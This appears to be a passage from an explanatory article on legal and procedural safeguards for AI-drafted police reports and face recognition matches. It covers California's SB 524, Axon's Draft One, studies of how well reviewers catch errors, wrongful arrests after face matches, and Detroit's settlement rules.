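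Utah's SB 180, also from 2025, requires a notice that AI was used and requires the officer to certify that they checked the report for accuracy. EFF says California's law "went even further" by requiring police to keep the first draft. Under Utah's rules alone, a lawyer would know that AI had helped with a report but not which sentences it wrote.

### One false sentence on its way to court

Fradella and White describe an error that ABC News in Australia reported in October 2026. Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats" against a woman's life, but on the footage she said there were no threats. An officer caught the mistake while testing the tool on an old case.

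Suppose the same thing happens in a live case in California. The officer corrects the address and the time, misses the sentence about threats, and signs the report. A supervisor approves it. The prosecutor reads that the man has threatened to kill someone, asks the judge to keep him in jail, and offers a plea deal on a more serious charge than the facts support. His lawyer has to decide whether to challenge the sentence about threats.

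| What the lawyer asks | Without the SB 524 records | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI help to write the report? | Unknown, unless the department uses a notice | Yes, according to the notice |
| Did the woman mention threats? | The footage has the answer, if the lawyer can identify and obtain it | The footage has the answer, and the audit trail identifies it |
| Where did the false sentence come from? | Only the officer's memory can help | It is in the first draft, so the officer did not add it while editing |
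| Did the officer check the footage? | Unknown, unless another log shows it | Unknown, unless another log shows it |

The footage exposes the error in both columns. The first draft shows what caused it, and a department that knows its software reversed a witness's answer can look for the same mistake in other cases.

Even the first draft may not show who was at fault. Draft One adds any details the officer speaks or types to the narrative, but Axon stores only the fact that the officer provided some, not what they were. If the officer had wrongly typed "prior threats" before generating the draft, the saved text would make the mistake look like the software's. The law does not require departments to keep the officer's notes, but a department that wants to know who introduced an error should keep them.

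If the man accepts the plea deal before his lawyer watches the footage, none of these records will help him unless someone reopens the case.

### How Axon and police departments have responded

Axon's guide now describes an option to keep the original draft. The company planned to release this option in December 2025 to support the new legislation. It is off by default so that departments do not store drafts before updating their policies. SB 524 does not specify how to keep first drafts, so a California department that leaves the option off has to save them some other way. EFF noted when the law passed that officers might have to do this themselves, in which case the record would depend on each officer remembering to save the draft before editing it.

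Administrators can also delete the draft too early. One setting deletes it along with the recordings it was based on, but the law requires a department to keep the draft as long as the report, which it may keep for longer than the recordings. Axon warns about this conflict in the guide. In one of Axon's systems, redacting part of a narrative when sealing a case also deletes the whole original draft, unless someone downloads it first.

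The guide also includes a usage report that lists Draft One activity across a department, which addresses one of EFF's complaints. Axon still does not save edited versions, and even if it did, it would miss some edits. In Aurora, Colorado, officers typically paste the draft into Microsoft Word, correct it there and then move it to the records system, a police spokesman told Westword, a Denver newspaper.

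The departments' preparations are easier to find than evidence of compliance. The San Diego Police Department (2025) issued an order to carry out SB 524, noting that the department needed a policy whether or not it used AI. The following July, it asked suppliers for information about report-writing tools, according to McWhinney (2026) in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*. KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) reported that Fresno's police were already using Draft One when the law passed. No public audit seems to show how many Californian departments have switched on draft retention, or whether anyone has compared a retained draft with the final report.

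Some prosecutors have acted on their own. The office covering Seattle refused to accept any narrative written with AI's help. According to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026), a small but growing number of Michigan departments use such tools, and Wayne County's prosecutor has urged caution. A prosecutor's refusal is a stronger incentive than a notice, but it works only if officers disclose that they used AI.

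### Whether officers correct the drafts

No published study seems to have counted how many false statements officers remove from AI drafts in ordinary work. The best-known trial, *No Man's Hand* (2024), randomly assigned officers to use Draft One or not and found that the tool did not reduce the time they spent on reports. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*, one of the researchers thinks checking and correcting drafts took up the time officers would have saved. That would be encouraging, but the trial did not measure corrections.

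Some officers do notice errors. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* quotes an email, obtained by Forbes, in which a Lafayette officer wrote that a newer Axon product, Form One, did not save time and had "inaccuracies that I will have to edit". The email doesn't show how many inaccuracies the officer missed.

A later experiment by Adams et al. tested whether supervisors could act as a second check. They gave 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 reviewers, all sergeants or above, who did not know which reports involved AI. The reviewers were no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports. They rated those reports as less accurate (p = 0.038), a drop from about the 50th to the 36th percentile according to the ACLU, a civil-liberties group. Yet they approved about 22% of reports on first reading, whether or not AI was used.

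These ratings measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, and the overall quality scores did not differ, so this is only moderate evidence that AI made the reports worse. It is more troubling that supervisors also found AI-assisted reports less complete but approved them at the same rate as other reports. A department should not count a supervisor's approval as a check on the draft unless the supervisor also looks at the footage.

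Studies outside policing suggest that reviewers would miss many errors. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), most editors restored an instruction that was obviously missing from an AI description of a video, but only two of 15 revised a subtle mistake about where a circle was drawn. The reversed answer about threats is a more serious error than the misplaced circle, but it would be just as easy to miss.

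A draft may also change what the officer remembers. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of it (*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*). The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), concludes that errors in such a report can distort memory of the incident, and that actively reviewing the report gave only partial protection. These participants only read about the incident, and the memory of an officer who attended one may be harder to change. Still, Axon's default statement has the officer confirm that the report matches "my recollection", so an officer whose memory had been altered by the draft could honestly confirm a false sentence.

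The retained drafts now make a direct test possible. A department could pick 100 drafts at random, have someone compare each with the footage before seeing the final report, and count how many of the draft's false statements the officer removed. It should also count any false statements the officer added.

### Face recognition and the "lead only" warning

Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and looks for similar sets in a database built from images such as driving-licence photos or mugshots. It returns a list of candidates, and an analyst usually picks one to pass to a detective. The result often carries a warning that it is an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest.

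The warning is correct. If the software wrongly matches one stranger in a million, a search of 10 million photos would return about ten innocent people, and the culprit might not be in the database. The detective needs evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as a phone record or a fingerprint.

A photo lineup doesn't provide that evidence, although it seems to. The software has already selected someone who resembles the person in the video. A witness who picks that face from six photographs may only be confirming the resemblance, much as a second caseworker adds little by agreeing with the first.

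Robert Williams's case shows how little the warning can achieve. In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit, and a search using a still from the security video returned Williams's old licence photo. The New York Times reported in 2020 that the document sent to detectives said in bold capitals that it was not a positive identification or probable cause for arrest. The detectives showed a lineup including his photo to a security contractor who had seen only the video. She picked him, and in January 2020 the police arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

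This warning was output-specific in that it was attached to a particular match, but its wording was the same on every match. It called for further investigation without specifying a check, so detectives could treat the lineup as sufficient.

### The wrongful arrests

In January 2025 the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. Basic checks would probably have cleared most of them. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos on his arms that the man in the video did not have. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in 2023 for a carjacking committed less than three weeks earlier, and nobody had described the robber as pregnant. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey for a crime committed while he was about 30 miles away.

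The Post also examined 23 police departments with detailed records of their searches. Fifteen had arrested people after the software identified them, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own policies. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

Those 15 departments may not be typical, because the newspaper could study only departments that kept detailed records and released them. Departments with poorer records might be better or worse. The count of eight is a minimum, because it includes only people who found out about the match and had the means to contest it. It leaves out anyone who pleaded guilty without knowing that software had identified them.

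A suspect may learn only by luck that police used face recognition. Williams learned about the match when one detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Randal Reid, a Georgia man, was arrested in 2022 for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The warrant application attributed the identification to a "credible source" and did not mention face recognition, so the judge who signed the warrant had no way to know that a warning should have accompanied the evidence.

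### Detroit's new rules

Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and a set of rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. Under the settlement:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a lineup that directly follows one.
- Police may not put a person in a lineup on the strength of a match alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.
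- Officers must have training on the technology, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit the cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The lineup rule is the most valuable because it prohibits the procedure that led to Williams's arrest. It also replaces a vague instruction to investigate with a specific condition that a prosecutor can check before approving a warrant. A detective could still interpret "independent" evidence too loosely, for example by counting a vague description of height and clothing. The audit could catch this, but only after the fact, and the department conducts it itself.

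### The police's case for the technology

Police value face recognition because it can produce a name when they have only a picture. In 2018 police in Maryland used it to identify the man who had killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper and was refusing to cooperate. New York's police department reported 9,850 requests for searches in 2019 and 2,510 possible matches, including possible matches in 68 murders and 66 rapes. These figures don't show how many of the matches were right or how many cases would have gone unsolved without them.

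Detroit's police chiefs blamed the wrongful arrests on poor detective work, not on the software. They were partly right, because detectives ignored tattoos and a pregnancy that the software was never meant to consider. But in 2020 James Craig, then the chief, made a rough guess that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police relied on it alone. If he was anywhere near right, correct identification depended heavily on further investigation, and the department relied on a printed warning to get detectives to do it.

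New York's police had said they knew of no false arrest in the city based on a facial recognition match. In 2025 they arrested Trevis Williams after a match and a lineup, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. A department that doesn't review its matches may sincerely believe it has made no such mistakes.

### Which safeguards an officer could skip

Criminal Legal News compares AI report-writing directly to facial recognition, warning that officers may sign AI-written reports without reading them, just as some officers arrested people on a face match without investigating further. The two cases differ mainly in the evidence outsiders could use to prove the error.

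The best evidence that a police report contains a false sentence is the body-camera footage, which the police usually hold. People wrongly arrested after a face match often had evidence of their own, such as a receipt, a tattoo or a witness to where they were. In both cases the proof came from something neither the AI nor the officer relying on it had written. The AI records, if anyone had kept them, then helped explain how the mistake had happened.

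| Safeguard | Can an officer satisfy or skip it without checking the facts? | What could reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on an AI-drafted report | Yes | The footage |
| AI notice | Yes, by deleting an automatic notice | The audit trail |
| Retained first draft | No, once an administrator has switched retention on | A missing or deleted draft |
| Audit trail of AI use | No, if the officer uses the department's own tool | A gap between the trail and the reports |
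| "Lead only" warning on a match | Yes | Evidence of innocence, once the person knows about the match |
| Detroit's ban on lineups from a match alone | Yes, by breaking the rule or stretching it | The warrant file and the audit |

The retained draft and the audit trail are the only two safeguards that don't rely on the officer at the moment of decision, and neither prevents errors. They also apply only to tools the department controls. An officer who pastes a transcript into a chatbot on a personal phone leaves no draft and no entry in the department's log. The report would then carry the notice SB 524 requires only if the officer admitted using the chatbot.
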